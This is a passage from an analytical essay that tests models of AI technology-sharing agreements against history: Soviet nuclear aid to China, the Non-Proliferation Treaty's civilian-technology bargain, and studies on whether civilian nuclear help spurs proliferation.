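Soviet help to China was the most ambitious of the four arrangements, because it was meant to include the atomic bomb. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces its history through Chinese and Russian archives. On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry. It would supply uranium enrichment equipment, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

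China gave political support in return, but didn't promise to stop its own research. Shen and Xia argue that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was repaying Mao Zedong for his support during a power struggle in Moscow. China also backed Soviet disarmament proposals in exchange for the help, and stopped when the help stopped, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. The deal can therefore be evidence of whether the leading side is willing to deliver, but not of whether the lagging side is willing to hold back.

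Like the leader in Stafford and Trager's model, the Soviet Union shared older technology with China and kept the newest. Its experts could lecture only on the bomb design of 1951. The R-2 missile it sent had already left Soviet service. Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's missile programme, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead.

Relations deteriorated in 1958, when China shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, without consulting its ally. During the crisis the Chinese got hold of an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, which Soviet advisers wanted to study. At first the Chinese refused to hand it over. When they did so months later, a crucial part of the heat-seeking system was missing. The Soviets believed the Chinese had either carelessly lost it or secretly kept it. Here the leader had to guess why something was missing, as the laggard does after a missed delivery.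 Khrushchev was already angry about the delay, and Shen and Xia count the incident among the reasons he decided not to deliver the bomb model.

China knew the model hadn't arrived but couldn't tell why. In April 1958 Khrushchev had assured Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that it would come soon. Soviet officials then asked for a special storeroom. When China built one, they said it wasn't secure enough. They approved it after China improved it, but still sent nothing. By one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year because nobody gave the order to move it.

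The CPSU Central Committee's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, finally gave Moscow's reasons for withholding the bomb design. Moscow was negotiating a nuclear test ban, and Western governments might abandon the talks if they learned of the transfer. China would also need at least two years to produce material for a bomb, so it didn't need the design yet. These reasons had some merit, but the letter left out Khrushchev's distrust of Mao. Shen and Xia find that he had made further help conditional on better relations.

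The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so bad luck in research can't explain the missing model. Yet it used excuses about storage and security to delay for 14 months, from Khrushchev's assurance to the letter. A sharing agreement would also need rules for such practical delays. Otherwise, a leader could use them to hide that it was withholding technology, even from a laggard that knew exactly what the leader had discovered.

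By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Of 30 industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete that September, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The US *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) judged that the withdrawal had greatly slowed China's programme. China still tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

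Soviet help had already built up China's ability to continue alone. The former head of the institute where the chief Soviet scientist worked recalled that its number of nuclear specialists grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China's bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

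So China kept the ability to race, which deters the leader from reneging in Stafford and Trager's model, but the Soviet Union still left the deal. Khrushchev had come to fear what China might do with a bomb, so every delivery looked more dangerous to him than it had in 1957. In the model, the leader's view of how dangerous the laggard is never changes.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each refused to give nuclear weapons to states that lacked them. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, cites the Soviet promise to China as a sign that this policy was starting to break down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restored the policy as a binding rule, under which states with nuclear weapons may not transfer them and the other members may not receive them.

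The treaty also appears to contain a trade. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

In Stafford and Trager's reading, civilian nuclear technology corresponds to ordinary AI discoveries and nuclear weapons correspond to TAI, although nuclear weapons, unlike TAI, already existed. The negotiating history gives this reading some support. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed only on a ban on transfers. Many other states objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, so the superpowers added the promise of civilian technology.

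Stafford and Trager also see the Goldilocks effect here. Several of the objecting states had been on a 1958 American list of countries that could build a bomb within a decade. In their view, these states were close enough to be a threat, but most were far enough behind to accept civilian help instead. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the gaps, so it is hard to say what outcome would have contradicted it.

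Swango (2014) rejects this reading entirely. He argues that the superpowers wanted the treaty mainly to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons. He says that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty.

Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over states that would have to give something up under the treaty. Swango himself writes that these states said they couldn't join a discriminatory system without receiving something in exchange. The two accounts are compatible here, because the superpowers may have cared only about stopping the spread of the bomb and still have had to offer other states something to get them to sign.

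His point about outsiders is more damaging. If a state can get the technology without joining, it loses little by staying out, and the threat of losing access can't deter members from reneging. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) offers a partial answer. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to demand that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. The treaty worked much like the trade in the model only from then on.

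Article IV sets no quantities or dates, so even today a state that gets very little can't easily show that anyone has broken a promise. The inspections cover only the other side of the bargain, the promise by members without nuclear weapons not to build any.

The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that American intelligence had warned of up to 15 countries with reasons to build nuclear weapons. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only five more countries have built them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave them up. But we can't credit the treaty with the whole difference, since some countries would have held back anyway, for instance because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them.

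### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

The treaty's trade may defeat its own purpose if civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this statistically with data on more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving technical assistance from the IAEA itself were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

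Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that sensitive nuclear transfers are an important cause of proliferation. Stafford and Trager cite this alongside the other two studies as evidence about civilian help, but Kroenig studied something narrower. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of his later work defines sensitive assistance as help that is critical for building nuclear weapons, such as weapon designs and weapons-grade material. Soviet help to China fits that definition much better than a research reactor for a treaty member does. His result is evidence of the danger of sharing the most dangerous technology, but only weak evidence against sharing the rest.

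Gibbons reaches a more favourable conclusion from case studies of how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements. She finds that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join, and names Indonesia, Japan and Egypt among the states that joined the treaty partly for this reason. Fuhrmann's data also offer some support for the treaty, since its members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

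These findings can all be true, because help may make each recipient more dangerous while the offer of help brings more states into the treaty. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 states would join the treaty without an offer of help, and 90 would join with one. Suppose also that a state outside the treaty has a 20% chance of starting a weapons programme, while a member has a 2% chance without help and a 4% chance with it.

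| | Members | Non-members | Expected weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help offered | 60 at 2% | 40 at 20% | 9.2 |
| Help offered, and joining restrains states | 90 at 4% | 10 at 20% | 5.6 |
| Help offered, but joining doesn't restrain the 30 new members | 60 at 4%, 30 at 22% | 10 at 20% | 11.0 |

In the second row, help doubles each member's risk, but the total still falls by more than a third. In the third row, the total rises because the 30 extra members sign to get the technology and remain as interested in the bomb as before. The dispute is therefore about whether membership changes what states do.

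None of these studies can fully settle that. States that don't want a bomb are more willing to sign a treaty against it, so members would look more restrained even if the treaty had no effect. The evidence against civilian help has a similar problem, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Case studies can show what officials said they wanted, but not how often such offers worked across states.

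Gibbons also warns that the trade weakens when suppliers compete. Egypt now buys nuclear technology from Russia and China and hasn't accepted the strictest inspection agreement. A leader in AI would have the same difficulty if the laggard could get similar technology from a supplier that asked for less.

### How well the models fit

None of these agreements failed because an honest leader had nothing to deliver. Intel had the 386, the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the treaty's suppliers already had civilian reactors. Bad luck mattered mainly for AMD, whose products weren't good enough to trade. So we can't learn from these cases how many missed deliveries a laggard should excuse or how long a suspension should last, even though the models are most detailed on these questions.

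The cases fit the models better on withholding. Intel and the Soviet Union both hid a decision not to share, and both gained time because the other side had only ambiguous evidence. Intel's secrecy also helped keep AMD from developing its own 386, and a dishonest leader in a sharing agreement would benefit in the same way.

The models' least realistic assumption is that the parties' interests stay the same. Intel turned against its agreement after a little over two years. The Soviet Union withheld the bomb model 20 months after promising it, and OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms twice in six months. A deal between AI developers would need a way to renegotiate, because terms that suit both sides at the start may not suit them for long.

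Nobody used anything like a grim trigger either. AMD kept hoping, Microsoft negotiated, and the Soviet Union continued to send China other military technology for a while after it withheld the bomb model. These responses look more like the milder penalties in the cartel models, but the parties improvised them, and a penalty can't deter a party that doesn't expect it.

Four cases are far too few to show how often any of this happens. If innocent misses ended 30% of all sharing agreements, four agreements picked at random would still include no such failure 24% of the time. These four also aren't a random sample. We know about Intel's intentions from a lawsuit and Khrushchev's from archives that opened decades later, whereas companies that share technology without falling out leave far fewer records for historians.
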